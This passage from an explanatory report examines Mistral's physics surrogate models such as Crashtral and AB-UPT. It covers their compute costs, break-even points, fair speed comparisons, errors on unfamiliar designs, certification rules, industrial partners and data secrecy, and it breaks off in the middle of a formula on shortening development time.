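Mistral says that Crashtral predicts a crash "in seconds". For a mesh of 20 million nodes, Razzaq gives a time of 9 seconds on an H200, a powerful NVIDIA data-centre GPU, but this covers only one frame, the state of the vehicle at one moment. Faisal mentions frames at intervals of 5 milliseconds. A crash that lasts 100 milliseconds has 20 of them after the start, which take

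$$20 \times 9\ \text{s} = 180\ \text{s}$$

or three minutes. For 150 milliseconds it would be four and a half minutes, and with a frame every millisecond, a 100-millisecond crash would take 15 minutes. This assumes that the network repeats all its work for every frame. It may be able to reuse some of it, since the undeformed mesh is always the same.

Three minutes is still much less than the 24 hours a solver may need for the most detailed models. Because the frames don't depend on one another, 20 GPUs could produce all of them in 9 seconds.

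The claim that predictions take seconds is more accurate for smaller meshes. If the time is proportional to the number of nodes, predicting one frame of a 2-million-node mesh takes 0.9 seconds, and predicting all 100 milliseconds of the crash takes 18 seconds. An engineer who only wants the final shape needs one frame. Calculating the OLC requires more frames, because it depends on the cabin's speed over most of the crash.

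Training on large meshes also takes a lot of memory, which grows in proportion to the mesh. One H200 is enough to train the medium-sized network on a mesh of 30 million nodes, and four can handle 60 million. The number of comparisons in the attention layers can grow faster than the mesh. With patches of 128 elements, a mesh of 20 million elements would need at least 156,000 tokens. This is 20 times the minimum for a million elements, so it requires 400 times as many comparisons.

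### Availability

Customers and partners such as Stellantis and Tata Consultancy Services are evaluating an early preview of Crashtral. Mistral has also put a demonstration online, where visitors can compare a prediction with the solver's result, or change a vehicle's design and watch the predicted crash.

The company plans to publish the weights on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, in January 2027. Carmakers will then be able to run the network on their own computers and fine-tune it on designs they don't want to share. Mistral also plans to offer fine-tuning through Forge, its service for customising models. Crashtral isn't a production tool yet, according to Faisal, and Mistral intends to add side and rear collisions in later versions.

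## What the speed costs and where solvers are still needed

A surrogate predicts a result in seconds, but someone first has to run the solver many times to produce its training data. The total computation also includes training, fine-tuning for each new product, the predictions, and the solver runs that check them.

### Counting the whole cost

Solver runs account for nearly all of AB-UPT's cost. Ashton, Fliessbach and colleagues ran each DrivAerML simulation for about 40 hours on 16 cloud computers with 96 cores each. Alkin, Bleeker and colleagues put the list price at $3 per computer per hour, so each run costs about $1,920 and the dataset about $1 million. The GPU costs in the table are based on an assumed price of $3 per hour for an H100.

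| Item | Computing | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| One DrivAerML solver run | 61,440 core-hours | $1,920 |
| 484 runs for training, validation and testing | 30 million core-hours | $929,000 |
| Training AB-UPT once | 7 GPU-hours | $21 |
| Predicting one car in full (estimate) | 100 GPU-seconds | $0.08 |

Developers train many networks before they settle on one, but even a thousand training runs would add only $21,000. The cost per prediction depends mostly on how often engineers use the network. The solver runs cost about $930 per car, half the price of a simulation, when spread over 1,000 cars, and $93 per car when spread over 10,000.

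The crash simulations used for training took much less computing. Razzaq gives about 12 million core-hours for Crashtral's 55,049 runs, or about 218 core-hours each, which would cost about $7 per run at the same cloud price. But these runs used fairly coarse meshes. Mistral says a run of the most detailed industrial models takes up to 24 hours. On 1,000 cores, a 24-hour run uses 24,000 core-hours and would cost $750.

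A solver run costs $7, so saving on computing is a weak reason to replace the solver. Engineers would gain mainly by not having to wait, though with the most detailed models they would also save money.

### When a surrogate saves simulations

Suppose engineers would otherwise simulate $D$ designs at a cost of $c_s$ each. To use a surrogate instead, they need $N$ solver runs for training or fine-tuning and $V$ for checking. Training costs $T$ and each prediction costs $c_p$. The surrogate is cheaper if

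$$(N + V)\,c_s + T + D\,c_p < D\,c_s, \qquad \text{or} \qquad D > \frac{N + V + T/c_s}{1 - c_p/c_s}$$

With the DrivAerML prices, $T/c_s$ is about 0.01 and $c_p/c_s$ is about 0.00004. Both are negligible, so the surrogate saves solver runs only if engineers would otherwise have simulated more than $N + V$ designs.

A reasonable value for $V$ is 19. If 19 checked designs and one new design are drawn at random from the same range, each of the 20 is equally likely to have the largest error, so there is a 95% chance that the new design's error is no larger than the largest error in the checks.

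Crashtral needed 44 new simulations to reach its target accuracy on an unfamiliar truck. Adding 19 simulations to check its predictions puts the break-even point at 63 designs. For the SHIFT-Wing aircraft, Alkin, Kurle and colleagues' model still predicted lift accurately after training on only 56 simulations, so with the same 19 checks the break-even point is 75. A company building something like the DrivAerML network from scratch, with the same data split, would have to replace more than 484 simulations to come out ahead.

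The rule is too strict for a company with an archive of suitable simulations, since it already has some of the $N$ simulations it needs. Counting every prediction as a saved simulation makes the rule too generous. A team that would have simulated 50 cars and now tries 5,000 with the model has saved at most 50 simulations, though it may well gain a separate benefit by finding a better car.

Fine-tuning also delays the first prediction. If each run takes 24 hours and the cluster can handle ten at a time, 44 runs take five days.

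Pre-training Crashtral also took nearly 40,000 simulation runs, though Mistral has already completed it. On the truck, pre-training on eight vehicles instead of one saved 64 runs. The seven extra vehicles took about 35,000 runs, so at that rate it would take about 550 new vehicles to save as many. The savings are larger with fine meshes. If a carmaker needs 10 fine-mesh simulations instead of 180, and each takes 32 times as much work as a coarse one, it saves the equivalent of 5,440 coarse runs per vehicle. The total saved would then exceed the whole pre-training set with the eighth vehicle.

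### Are the speed comparisons fair?

A claim that a network is a thousand times faster than a solver depends on which solver was used for the comparison. In *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, McGreivy and Hakim (2024) reviewed 82 papers that used machine learning to solve equations from fluid mechanics and related fields. In 76 of them, the researchers claimed to have outperformed a standard solver. McGreivy and Hakim judged that 60 of those 76 had used a weak baseline.

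They propose two rules. The first is to compare the methods at equal accuracy or equal running time, because a solver can always run faster by giving up accuracy. If an engineer doubles the time step and the width of the cells in all three directions, the solver does a sixteenth of the work. Without the first rule, a less accurate run of the same solver could count as a 16-fold speedup. The second rule is to compare with an efficient solver for the problem at hand, because some methods are orders of magnitude slower than others.

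McGreivy and Hakim then repeated ten of the comparisons with better solvers. In nine cases the better solver was at least a hundred times faster than the original solver, and in seven it also beat the network. One of the seven beaten networks, by Kochkov and colleagues, had a reported speedup of up to 80 times. The 60 papers with weak comparisons include earlier work by Brandstetter and by Mishra, two of the three researchers who later wrote *Fluid Intelligence*.

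The review predates AB-UPT, and the repeated tests were mostly one- or two-dimensional problems with simple shapes, for which very efficient solvers exist. Nobody has a comparably efficient solver for a whole car. But the first rule still applies to cars, and the usual comparison breaks it. The 40-hour DrivAerML simulation is the reference for AB-UPT's predictions, and AB-UPT's surface pressures differ from it by about 4%. A fair comparison would use a faster simulation with a similar error.

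RANS is the obvious candidate. In a qualitative table, Alkin, Bleeker and colleagues give AB-UPT and RANS the same accuracy grade, one step below the hybrid method. They add that the two are hard to compare because RANS can't reproduce some effects, such as strong separation, that a network trained on hybrid simulations can learn. The next table shows estimates of how the speedup changes with the solver used for comparison. The estimates assume that a RANS run takes three hours and that GPUs make it ten times faster, which *Fluid Intelligence* gives as the typical gain.

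| Solver | Time per car | Speedup, full prediction (100 s) | Speedup, surface only (6 s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid, conventional cluster | 40 hours | 1,440 | 24,000 |
| Hybrid, GPUs | 4 hours | 144 | 2,400 |
| RANS, conventional cluster | 3 hours | 108 | 1,800 |
| RANS, GPUs | 18 minutes | 11 | 180 |

These are waiting times, and the network uses one GPU where a solver may use many, so the difference in computation is larger than the difference in time. The same network's speedup ranges from 11-fold to 24,000-fold. For an engineer who needs only drag and lift, the speedup is large even against the fastest solver in the table.

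The last row is also the least certain, because not every solver gains equally from a GPU. Ashton and colleagues explain this with a ratio called arithmetic intensity:

$$I = \frac{\text{arithmetic operations}}{\text{bytes moved from memory}}$$

A GPU calculates much faster than it can fetch numbers from memory, so it works best when $I$ is high. Solvers that advance in many small, simple time steps often meet this condition. RANS solvers usually solve a large system of linked equations at each iteration, so memory access tends to limit their speed, although newer GPUs and algorithms have reduced the problem.

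As solvers get faster, the other steps take up a larger share of the total time. Creating the mesh for a DrivAerML car takes up to an hour, which is a small part of a 41-hour job but a fifth of a five-hour one. A network that works directly from a CAD file skips this step.

GPU solvers reduce the network's speed advantage but hardly change the break-even point. They speed up the training runs by the same factor as the runs that the network replaces, so $N + V$ stays the same. Luminary Cloud already used a GPU solver to produce the SHIFT-SUV and SHIFT-Wing data.

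Researchers have since fixed some of the problems in the review. The UPT and NeuralDEM papers time the network and solver on the same processors, so their speedups of 40 and 250 times don't come from better hardware. For cars, *A Benchmarking Framework for AI models in Automotive Aerodynamics* (2025) tests networks on DrivAerML, and *CarBench* added an independent test. Shared tests make it harder to favor one network unfairly over another. To satisfy McGreivy and Hakim's first rule, someone would also have to run a solver that needs less computation on the same test cars and measure its error the same way.

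McGreivy and Hakim also object that speed comparisons leave out the computing needed for data and training. *Fluid Intelligence* includes both in its formulas for the total computing a general flow model would need.

### Outside the training data

Training reduces a network's error on the examples it receives but does not control its error elsewhere. A solver also makes errors on unusual designs, but it applies the same equations to them as to any other design. *Automotive Crash Dynamics Modeling Accelerated with Machine Learning*, by Nabian and colleagues at NVIDIA and General Motors, rates solvers "high" and networks "low" for flexibility on new physics or unfamiliar cases, because a network needs new data and more training to handle them.

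It is easy to leave the familiar range without noticing. DrivAerML cars vary in 16 parameters. Suppose a new design has a random value for each, and call a value extreme if it lies in the outer 10% of its range. The chance that none of the 16 is extreme is

$$0.9^{16} \approx 0.19$$

so four out of five designs are unusual in at least one respect. A combination of ordinary values can be rare too, as with the few estate cars whose lift AB-UPT predicted poorly.

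A design can even be unfamiliar when its shape is not. Ashton and colleagues divide the input of a flow simulation into six parts: the geometry, its clean-up, the boundary conditions, the mesh, the physics model and the numerical method. DrivAerML and DrivAerNet++ both include the notchback DrivAer, but they differ in most of the other parts:

| | DrivAerML | DrivAerNet++ |
|---|---|---|
| Physics model | hybrid, changing over time | RANS, steady |
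| Cells in the air | 160 million | 23 million |
| Wheels | still | turning |
| Numerical method | central/upwind | upwind |

Ashton and colleagues plotted the drag coefficients of the notchbacks in DrivAerML and DrivAerNet++, and the ranges overlap only partly. They doubt that training a network on both sets would improve its predictions for a DrivAer-like car. The limited overlap helps to explain why Nerrise and colleagues' networks, trained on DrivAerML, did so badly on DrivAerNet++.

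The user gets little warning when a case differs from the training data, because the network returns a smooth, plausible field either way. With a network like AB-UPT, which can predict the velocity at any point, an engineer can partly check the prediction by calculating $\nabla \cdot \vec{u}$. This should be zero in air of constant density, even for the time-averaged flow. A large value means that the predicted flow doesn't conserve mass, but a wrong flow can also conserve mass, so a small value is only weak evidence that the prediction is right. The engineer can't check the balance of forces in the same way, because the averaged equations contain the Reynolds stress, which AB-UPT doesn't predict.

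### Why an optimiser finds the errors

Engineers often want to use a surrogate in an optimiser, a program that tries thousands of designs and picks the one with the best predicted result. The surrogate's errors do more harm here than they do for a design chosen at random. A car's predicted drag can be low because its actual drag is low or because the network has underestimated it, and the optimiser is more likely to pick the car in either case.

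The size of the effect can be calculated in a simple case. Let the true drag of the candidates vary with a standard deviation of $s$, and let the network's errors be independent of it, with a standard deviation of $\sigma$ and an average of zero. If both follow a bell curve, the best of 1,000 predictions lies about 3.24 standard deviations below the average. The predicted and the true improvement are then, on average,

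$$\Delta_{pred} = 3.24\,\sqrt{s^2 + \sigma^2}, \qquad \Delta_{true} = 3.24\,\frac{s^2}{\sqrt{s^2 + \sigma^2}}$$

Suppose the network's error is 3 drag counts. Early in a project, the candidates differ a lot, and $s$ might be 10 counts. The candidate the network ranks best then appears to be 34 counts better than average and is actually 31 counts better. Late in a project, the candidates are similar, and $s$ may be only 3 counts. The top-ranked candidate then appears to be 14 counts better than average but is only 7 counts better, so half of the apparent improvement is network error.

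So a surrogate is more useful for finding a promising range of designs than for choosing the final one within it. The calculation is also optimistic because it assumes that errors are equally large everywhere. An optimiser that can change the shape freely tends to move towards the edge of the training data, where errors are larger and more likely to make a design look better than it is.

One remedy is to estimate how uncertain each prediction is. A common method is an ensemble: several networks, trained from different random starting weights, all predict the drag of the same car. If $M$ networks predict $\hat{c}_1, \dots, \hat{c}_M$ with an average of $\bar{c}$, their disagreement is

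$$u = \sqrt{\frac{1}{M-1}\sum_{m=1}^{M} (\hat{c}_m - \bar{c})^2}$$

The optimiser can then minimise $\bar{c} + k u$ instead of $\bar{c}$, where $k$ sets the penalty for disagreement. Suppose one car has predictions of 0.248, 0.250 and 0.252, and another has 0.236, 0.246 and 0.256. The second has the lower average, 0.246 against 0.250, but its disagreement is 0.010 against 0.002. With $k = 1$, it scores 0.256 against 0.252, so the optimiser prefers the first car.

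Ensembles add little to the cost. Alkin, Bleeker and colleagues already trained AB-UPT five times on DrivAerML to report the median result. Training five networks takes about 35 GPU-hours, or $105 at the assumed price, which is roughly a twentieth of the cost of one solver run. But all five learn from the same cars, so if a new car is very different from those, the networks may all give the same wrong answer.

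A solver doesn't share that weakness, so the safest approach is to simulate the best candidates and add the results to the training data. Engineers would do this in rounds. The optimiser proposes perhaps ten designs, the solver computes them, the network trains on the results, and the search starts again. They can stop when the solver confirms the predicted improvement. Each round adds data on the kinds of design where the optimiser has been exploiting the network's errors. Ten runs can be enough to improve the network's predictions greatly, as Nerrise and colleagues showed when they fine-tuned Transolver on SHIFT-SUV cars.

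Five such rounds take 50 solver runs, which count towards $V$. The 19 random checks don't replace these runs, because the 95% guarantee holds only for designs drawn at random from the same range as the checked ones, and an optimiser doesn't select designs at random.

### What a general flow model would still need

A model trained on so many kinds of flow that few cases were unfamiliar would make all of this easier. *Fluid Intelligence* discusses what it would take to build one. Brandstetter, who co-wrote the paper, came to Mistral with Emmi AI, and Mistral lists the paper among the foundations of its Physics AI.

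They begin with a limit that more data can't remove. If a solver's results differ from reality by $\varepsilon$, a large enough network trained on $N$ of them has an error of roughly

$$\text{error} \sim \varepsilon + \frac{1}{N^{\beta}}$$

where $\beta$ measures how fast the network learns from additional examples. With more simulations, the second term shrinks towards zero and the first stays.

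Better simulations lower the limit but take much more computing. In large-eddy simulation, the computing per run grows roughly as $1/\varepsilon^4$, because the cells have to shrink in three directions and the time steps have to shrink too. Halving $\varepsilon$ takes 16 times as much computing per run. The network also needs more runs to make use of the added accuracy. If $\beta$ were 0.5, it would need four times as many, and total computing would rise 64-fold.

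Training could eventually become the larger expense. This depends on $\alpha$, which measures how fast the error falls as the network grows. Other studies put it between 0.2 and 0.3. By the formulas in *Fluid Intelligence*, the ratio of training cost to data cost changes with the number of runs as

$$\frac{C_{training}}{C_{data}} \sim N^{\beta\,(1/\alpha - 4)}$$

For $\alpha = 0.2$ the exponent is $\beta$, so the cost of training eventually overtakes the cost of the solver runs. For $\alpha = 0.3$ the exponent is negative, and the solver runs make up a growing share of the total cost. The turning point, $\alpha = 0.25$, is in the middle of the measured range. For today's car models, training still costs far less than the solver runs. Training AB-UPT, for example, cost $21.

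Ashton and colleagues conclude that the best route is to keep more of what a detailed simulation computes. A large-eddy simulation calculates the flow at many thousands of moments, but researchers usually keep only the average, which gives one training example. Keeping snapshots from different moments would give many. Neighbouring snapshots are almost identical, so a hundred of them are less useful for training than a hundred separate simulations, but they take no extra solver time. They are hard to store because each can fill several gigabytes. One option is to train the network while the solver is running and save only what is needed afterwards.

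A general model would also need the turbulence model, the mesh and the numerical method as explicit inputs, because the shape of a car doesn't indicate whether the user wants the RANS result or the hybrid one. Language models can do without such labels because the wording of a text shows whether it comes from an encyclopedia or a chat forum. Measurements could help correct the solvers' errors, but they cover only scattered points, and conditions on a road or in flight never repeat exactly.

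Crashtral's results support part of this programme, but its training examples differed mainly in the vehicle simulated. A general flow model would also have to work across different solvers, speeds and kinds of flow.

### Verification and certification

Mistral reserves solvers for verification and edge cases. In engineering, verification means only checking that a program solves its equations correctly, as distinct from validation, which compares its results with measurements. A solver's user can verify a result by refining the mesh until the answer stops changing. A surrogate has no equivalent check; adding anchors improves AB-UPT's predictions up to a point, but they converge on what the network has learned, which may be wrong.

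The validation of a surrogate also depends on how well its solver matches physical tests, and for crashes that match needs more work. Crashtral's training data come from OpenRadioss, which has been open source only since September 2022. *CarCrashNet* compares OpenRadioss results for a Toyota Yaris with published crash tests and with results from the established solver LS-DYNA. It calls this comparison an initial step because public validation of OpenRadioss for car crashes is still developing.

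US aviation rules accept calculations in place of tests only under strict conditions. For the flight characteristics of large aircraft, section 25.21 of the airworthiness standards requires tests on an aircraft of the type, or calculations that are based on test results and equally accurate. For strength, section 25.307 permits structural analysis only for structures on which experience has shown the method to be reliable, and the manufacturer must test any others. A network trained on earlier wings might meet this condition for a similar wing, but not for a new kind of structure, on which its reliability has not been shown.

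Regulation 2018/858 lets carmakers in the European Union use virtual tests for a list of requirements. The manufacturer must first show that the mathematical model gives results comparable to those of a physical test. In the United States, carmakers certify their own vehicles and may rely on simulation if they exercise reasonable care, but the safety agency NHTSA uses real crash tests to check compliance.

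The rules for measuring fuel consumption even contain a number. Under UN Regulation 154, a manufacturer may use simulation to determine how optional equipment, such as different wheels, changes a car's drag. The change in drag coefficient times frontal area must be accurate to within 0.015 square metres. For a car with DrivAerML's frontal area of 2.17 square metres, that is

$$\frac{0.015}{2.17} \approx 0.007$$

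or 7 drag counts. The manufacturer must also validate the simulated flow against measurements. An error of 7 counts is within reach of a good surrogate on familiar cars, but a close match with the solver would not be enough, because the solver's own error counts towards the same limit.

Mistral writes in its post on Crashtral that physical tests remain the final reference for crashes. Each test destroys a prototype, so carmakers test few designs this way and simulate thousands. Mistral proposes that engineers first search widely with the Crashtral network, then run detailed simulations and physical tests on the most promising designs.

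## Which engineering work the models target and who uses them

In its May announcement, Mistral named three uses for Physics AI: designing products, designing the tools and processes that make them, and tracking a machine's behaviour while it runs. Its plan for crashes is an example of product design, with a wide search using the network followed by detailed simulations of the best candidates.

### Product design, production and digital twins

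Product design covers the hardware itself, such as a car body, a wing or a motor. If four metal sheets in the front structure of a car could each have one of six thicknesses, there would be $6^4 = 1{,}296$ combinations. A solver that takes 12 hours per crash would need 648 days to simulate them one after another. Crashtral probably needs about 18 seconds per crash for a mesh of 2 million nodes, so it could predict all of them on one GPU in about six and a half hours. A carmaker with a large cluster would run many simulations in parallel, but it would still not run 1,296 of them to choose the thicknesses of four sheets.

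Mistral wants its models to propose designs as well as evaluate them, and it wants people who aren't simulation specialists to use the models. This wider use carries a risk, because a network's wrong answers look as smooth as its right ones, and non-specialists are less likely to notice errors.

Tooling and process design concerns moulds, dies, fixtures and machine settings. To make a car door, for example, a press forces sheet steel into a die while a clamp holds the edge of the sheet. If the clamp is too loose the metal wrinkles, and if it is too tight the metal tears. Suppose two dies have these scrap rates:

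| | Loose clamp | Tight clamp |
|---|---|---|
| Die A | 4% | 6% |
| Die B | 5% | 1% |

A team that chooses the die first, with the clamp loose, picks A, then finds that tightening the clamp makes things worse and settles for 4%. Only a team that tries all the combinations finds the 1%. With 20 dies and 20 clamp settings, choosing one after the other takes about 40 simulations, while trying every combination takes 400. This is why Mistral expects fast predictions to let engineers optimise tools and settings together. None of the papers that Mistral cites covers pressing or moulding. The closest example is in NeuralDEM, where the network predicted how the slope of a hopper's walls affects the way it empties.

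A digital twin is a virtual model of a particular machine or plant, kept up to date with sensor data. Mistral's examples include turbines, batteries and chemical reactors. A reactor operator might want to know how blowing in more air would change the mixing, without trying it on the real reactor. The twin would need to work out the reactor's present state from the sensors, predict the next minute with both the current and the increased airflow, and finish before that minute is over.

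NeuralDEM's network for a fluidised bed reactor would be too slow for a digital twin. It took 11 seconds to simulate 3 seconds, so a one-minute forecast would take 220 seconds, and real reactors are larger than the simulated one. The hopper network is fast enough, needing 1.4 seconds for a process of up to 40 seconds. A digital twin would also have to work out the reactor's current state from sensors, which measure only a few points, and many different states could produce the same readings. In Emmi AI's tests, the networks got their inputs from simulations, where every value is known. Of the three uses, digital twins are therefore the furthest from anything Mistral or Emmi AI has demonstrated.

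### Which tasks have published results

Mistral lists 21 tasks in five industries where it says Physics AI is "creating immediate value". The table shows which of these tasks Mistral or Emmi AI has published a test for and which are so far only aims.

| Industry | Published result | Stated aim only |
|---|---|---|
| Aerospace | airflow around the aircraft | propulsion, aeroelasticity, strength of structures, control of heat |
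| Automotive | airflow around the car, crashes | motors, battery temperature |
| Electronics and semiconductors | none | heat in chips and packages, signal and power integrity, cooling of racks and data centres, lithography optics |
| Energy and utilities | none | wind and gas turbines, grid equipment, reactor thermal-hydraulics, underground flow and reservoirs |
| Industrial equipment | none | heat exchangers, pumps and compressors, electric motors, tooling design |

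Three of the 21 tasks on the list have a result. Another company, Luminary, has a correction for wings that bend in a wind tunnel, which is related to a fourth task, aeroelasticity (how a structure's bending and the airflow affect each other). Emmi AI's results on granular material and fusion plasma don't correspond to any task on the list.

The three tasks with results all have public shapes that anyone is free to simulate: the DrivAer, NASA's airliner and the NHTSA vehicle models. No public equivalent exists for the inside of a lithography machine, which prints circuits onto chips with light. Some of the other tasks also involve different physics. Electric motors and signal integrity depend on electromagnetism, which a network trained on airflow has not learned. For most of the listed tasks, industrial companies hold the retraining data in their archives.

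### Eight companies and what they have agreed

Mistral and press reports connect eight companies with this work. None has announced using a physics model in production or published a measured result from one.

| Company | Simulation involved | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| BMW | crashes | partnership, model in development |
| Stellantis | frontal crashes, with Crashtral | evaluation |
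| Tata Motors | crashes, presumably with Crashtral | exploring a collaboration |
| Tata Consultancy Services | frontal crashes, with Crashtral | evaluation, and integrator for carmakers |
| Airbus | not specified | partnership |
| ASML | surrogate models, subject not specified | partnership, early work |
| Safran | not specified | partner, no project described |
| Siemens Energy | not specified | partner, no project described |

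**BMW** has the most clearly described project. Mistral (2026) announced on 21 May that the two companies would develop AI models for crash simulation from BMW's data and engineering knowledge. BMW Group has more than a petabyte (a million gigabytes) of past crash simulations and wants to use such data to train what it calls Large Industry Models. It describes the collaboration as a first step towards using AI in other parts of vehicle development. According to Auffray's *Sur l'IA industrielle, BMW repense l'analyse des crash tests*, the company is already considering aerodynamics, robotics and production.

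The project may be meant to help engineers interpret simulations they have already run, rather than to produce a surrogate like Crashtral, which predicts crashes that nobody has simulated. In a July article, BMW Group (2026) says the aim is to analyse virtual crash tests faster. The model could identify where a structure absorbs energy, how a material behaves under stress, and which anomalies an engineer should look at. Mistral's *AI Now Summit 2026* (2026) describes "multimodal reasoning models on engineering data", which also fits this interpretation. BMW may want both kinds of model, but the two companies have not announced a surrogate.

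The projects are easy to confuse, especially because Dotson describes Crashtral's training data as "petabyte-scale" too. That data came from ten public vehicle models. Faisal presents Crashtral as building on Mistral's work with carmakers, including BMW, but does not say that any BMW data was used to build it.

If Crashtral's 55,049 simulations take up about one petabyte, each takes up roughly 18 gigabytes. At that size, even 2,000 simulations a week would fill a petabyte in about six months. This suggests that a BMW archive that has grown over a long time leaves out many runs or much of the detail in each, and a model can't learn from data that BMW didn't keep.

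**Stellantis**, the maker of Jeep, Peugeot and Fiat cars, is testing Crashtral on its own crash data, Faisal reports. The company was a Mistral customer long before, but for language models rather than tools that predict physics. In October 2025, Stellantis announced that it would extend generative AI across the company, beginning with sales and aftersales. Mistral's *Building a more intelligent car* (2026) is also about language models, including an assistant for drivers. Automotive Testing Technology International lists a chatbot for searching car-parts databases and a tool that looks for trends in feedback from development vehicles.

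The Crashtral evaluation could show how many Stellantis simulations the network needs before it is accurate on a current production car. Mistral's own tests don't show this, because Mistral trained and tested the network on public vehicle models. Neither company has published a figure yet.

**Tata Motors** is at an earlier stage. Faisal says only that the Indian carmaker is exploring a collaboration.

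**Tata Consultancy Services** (TCS), from the same group of companies, is a systems integrator, a company that installs and adapts other companies' software for clients. On 28 May TCS became the first global integrator for Mistral Forge, with banking, manufacturing, healthcare and the public sector as the first target industries. It is also setting up a centre for Mistral projects with early access to unfinished models. By December it was evaluating Crashtral for industrial use. Technuter's *TCS selected as the first systems integrator* (2026) reports that TCS will bring the model to carmakers around the world. TCS is therefore mainly a sales and installation partner, and its involvement does not show that a carmaker has adopted the model.

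**Airbus** has the broadest but least specific agreement. It covers commercial aircraft, helicopters, defence and space, from initial design to "on-board capabilities". Timothée Lacroix, Mistral's chief technology officer, said the aims include faster innovation and better flight safety (Quartz, 2026). The companies have not said which simulations a network would replace. External aerodynamics is the most likely candidate because it is the only aerospace task with a published result, but "on-board capabilities" could refer to something other than simulation.

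**ASML**, the Dutch company that makes lithography machines, has started working with Mistral on surrogate models, control loops and the design of high-performance parts. A control loop measures something, such as the position of a moving part, and continually corrects it. The loop has to react within milliseconds, so a network that takes seconds could help engineers design it but couldn't run inside it. Mistral says the purpose is to demonstrate that such AI can create value, which suggests the work is a trial. ASML is also Mistral's largest shareholder, so its interest is weaker evidence of demand than a contract with an unconnected company would be.

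The only customer figure that looks like a measured result comes from ASML. VentureBeat (2026) quotes an ASML representative who said in a video at Mistral's conference that a joint solution is "120 times faster with a similar accuracy". The solution helps field engineers diagnose faults in machines at customers' factories. The representative did not give the times being compared or say how accuracy was measured, and did not describe the solution as a physics model. It might equally be a language model that searches manuals and fault records.

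Mistral names **Safran**, which makes aircraft engines, and **Siemens Energy**, which makes turbines and grid equipment, in its May post but gives no details about either. The list of tasks includes propulsion, gas turbines and grid equipment, but no source connects either company with a particular project.

The Next Web's *Mistral launches Industrial Engineering AI with Airbus, BMW and EDF* also lists the French electricity company EDF and the shipping company CMA CGM as launch customers, but describes no simulation at either. VentureBeat reports that CMA CGM uses a search toolkit and a speech model from Mistral to process audio and send alerts within 15 seconds. Neither article describes what EDF does with Mistral's products, so this coverage doesn't show that either company uses Physics AI.

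Mistral wrote in December that ten leading companies in the automotive, aerospace, semiconductor and manufacturing industries had chosen it in 2026 as a partner for AI in engineering. That number covers all of its engineering products, including language models. As The Next Web pointed out in May, Mistral has not disclosed contract values or the scope of any deployment, so outsiders can't tell a pilot from a large programme.

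### Agents that call physics models

Mistral sells Physics AI as part of Mistral for Industrial Engineering, a package it launched at its first conference in Paris in late May. The package also includes language models, tools for training models and building automated workflows, a coding agent, computing infrastructure, and the services of Mistral's engineers. An agent here is a language model that carries out a task in several steps by calling other programs.

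Engineers are meant to state what they want and check the results, while the software does the steps in between. Suppose an engineer asks for a lighter front beam that keeps the occupant load criterion below 25 g. The language model would turn the request into limits on weight and deceleration. It would then call a CAD program to change the beam, send the new mesh to the physics model, which predicts the deceleration, and use that prediction to choose the next change. After enough rounds, it would submit the best few designs to a solver.

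Such a loop depends on fast predictions. If a solver takes 12 hours per round, a search of 50 rounds takes 25 days. With an 18-second prediction per round, it takes 15 minutes, plus the time needed to change the shape and the mesh.

Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, told the conference that the company now has both kinds of model and is combining them. Its chief scientist, Guillaume Lample, said that the next large language model, Mistral Large 4, would be better at fluid dynamics and computer-aided design. Mistral hasn't published a test of an agent that uses Crashtral or AB-UPT, but Ito and colleagues, working outside Mistral, have built a system of this type, designed to make car fronts less dangerous to pedestrians' legs.

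A language model takes the user's request in ordinary words and runs the system's other components. A search program, NSGA-II, generates many designs, keeps those that no other design beats on every goal, and varies them to make the next generation. A surrogate model predicts the leg injuries for each design in seconds instead of hours. Another program reshapes a 3D model of the car to match the chosen design, and a model that processes both images and text helps the user compare the results.

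The surrogate's average $R^2$ was 0.87, so its typical error was about $\sqrt{0.13} = 0.36$ of the standard deviation among designs. That is good enough to discard bad designs but not to rank similar ones. The researchers therefore give each prediction a range, using a method called conformal prediction. In its common form, engineers take $n$ designs that the network wasn't trained on, compare its predictions with the solver's results, and sort the errors by size. For a range that should contain the solver's value with probability $1 - \alpha$, they pick the error in position

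$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up, and add it to and subtract it from each new prediction. With 99 designs and a probability of 90%, $k$ is 90. If the 90th-smallest error is 20 newton-metres and the network predicts a bending moment of 250 in the shin, the range is 230 to 270.

The rule of 19 checks is the same method with $n = 19$ and $\alpha = 0.05$, which gives $k = 19$, the largest of the 19 errors. As with the general method, the probability doesn't hold for designs that a search program has picked out, so an agent that works through thousands of designs without supervision needs regular checks by a solver.

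### Forge and the secrecy of designs

Every one of these uses requires the customer's own data at some point. Mistral's service for this is Forge, announced in March 2026. With Forge, companies train the model itself on their data, which changes its weights, instead of letting it look things up in their documents, as many companies do with language models. VentureBeat lists ASML, Ericsson and the European Space Agency among the early Forge partners, but doesn't say that any of them has used it for a physics model. Mistral plans to offer fine-tuning of Crashtral through Forge after it releases Crashtral's weights.

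For a carmaker, the training data would be meshes of its vehicles and a solver's results, which are among its most sensitive files. A finite element model of an unreleased car contains the shape and thickness of every structural part, the materials, and the position of every weld. A competitor could use it to learn what the car looks like and how it achieves its crash rating. Mistral's Neil Ashton told Dotson that the engineering sector is "deeply sensitive about its IP and its data".

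Mistral therefore intends to let carmakers run and train Crashtral on their own machines, so that their designs never have to leave the company. Open weights let them do this without Mistral's involvement, and a single H200 is enough for much of the work. Customers that prefer to rent can use Mistral's data centres. Mistral bought the cloud software firm Koyeb in February and has built its technology into Mistral Studio so that customers can choose between their own machines and Mistral's. The French bank BNP Paribas already runs Mistral's language models on its own premises for security reasons.

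A carmaker that keeps its data in-house has to guard the fine-tuned network just as carefully, because the weights contain information about how its cars deform. Anyone with a copy of the network could use it to predict how similar designs would behave in a crash.

Crashtral did better than single-vehicle networks because it learned from eight vehicles at once. When manufacturers keep their data secret and each fine-tune a private copy, they don't get that benefit from one another. Secrecy also makes published customer results less likely, because a carmaker that tests the network on an unreleased car has little reason to tell anyone how well the network did.

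### Could car development take two years instead of three?

Johannes Brandstetter told Dotson that carmakers spend roughly 30% of the time between initial design and production on crash simulation, and that faster predictions could reduce car development from three years to two. This is a forecast by an executive of the company that sells the model, and no carmaker has reported such a saving.

His own figures allow a rough check. If crash simulation takes up a fraction $f$ of a project of length $T$, and that part becomes $s$ times faster, the new length is

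$$T_{new} = T\left(1 - f + \frac{f}{s}\right)$$

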